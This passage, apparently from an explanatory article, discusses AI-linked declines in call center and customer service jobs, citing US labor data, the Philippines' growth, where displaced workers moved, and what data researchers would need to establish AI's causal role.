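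US figures suggest a faster decline. The number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, in a year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles*. That net loss in one occupation in one country equals almost three quarters of the 176,000 global job cuts. Some of the lost US jobs may have gone abroad.

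The Philippines, the usual counterexample, nearly doubled its call center employment between 2016 and 2025, Fortune reported. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI may help countries like it by reducing the language barrier, which makes it easier for companies to hire across borders. Most of the Philippines' growth came before the worldwide decline began in 2024, so it doesn't contradict Revelio's numbers, but it suggests that the losses will be uneven and that some countries may gain jobs for a while even as the total shrinks.

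Few workers who left call centers in middle-income countries moved into the kinds of jobs that were growing. Of those who changed occupation, 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Better office jobs were being created in the same countries, which fits the view that companies are changing roles, but they mostly went to other people. The exposed office jobs in poorer countries have been a way into steady work for women and young people, according to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs.

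### What data would settle the questions

To find out whether the cuts would have happened without AI, researchers would need to know when each company adopted which AI tools, and compare its layoffs with those of similar companies that adopted later. Raymond and Dillon's method could do this for the agents that companies bought in 2025 and 2026, since AI companies also sell upgrades through contracts with fixed review dates. But software vendors rarely share their records of who bought what and when. To judge a single company such as Block, outsiders would still need figures on automated work, which employers rarely publish.

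Answering the question about exposed occupations mostly requires better data on young workers. The gap between 13.2 points in the payroll sample and 2.2 points in the national survey is too large to leave unexplained. Government surveys cover the whole country but include too few 22- to 25-year-olds in each occupation, while ADP's data include many of them but come from an atypical set of employers. A national record of every worker's pay, age and occupation would resolve this, and different agencies already hold some of that information. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps what the US government collects. Monthly counts of hires by occupation would be especially useful, because the official counts are by industry and don't show whether a bank has stopped hiring analysts or cashiers.

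To find out whether the losses exceed the jobs created, researchers would have to follow both workers and companies for several years. They would need to track what happened to workers after a layoff, including their pay, count jobs at companies too new to appear in ADP's fixed sample, and estimate how many people employers would otherwise have hired. Most large listed companies publish their total staff at least once a year, so a layoff tracker could help a little by listing those figures from before and after the cuts.
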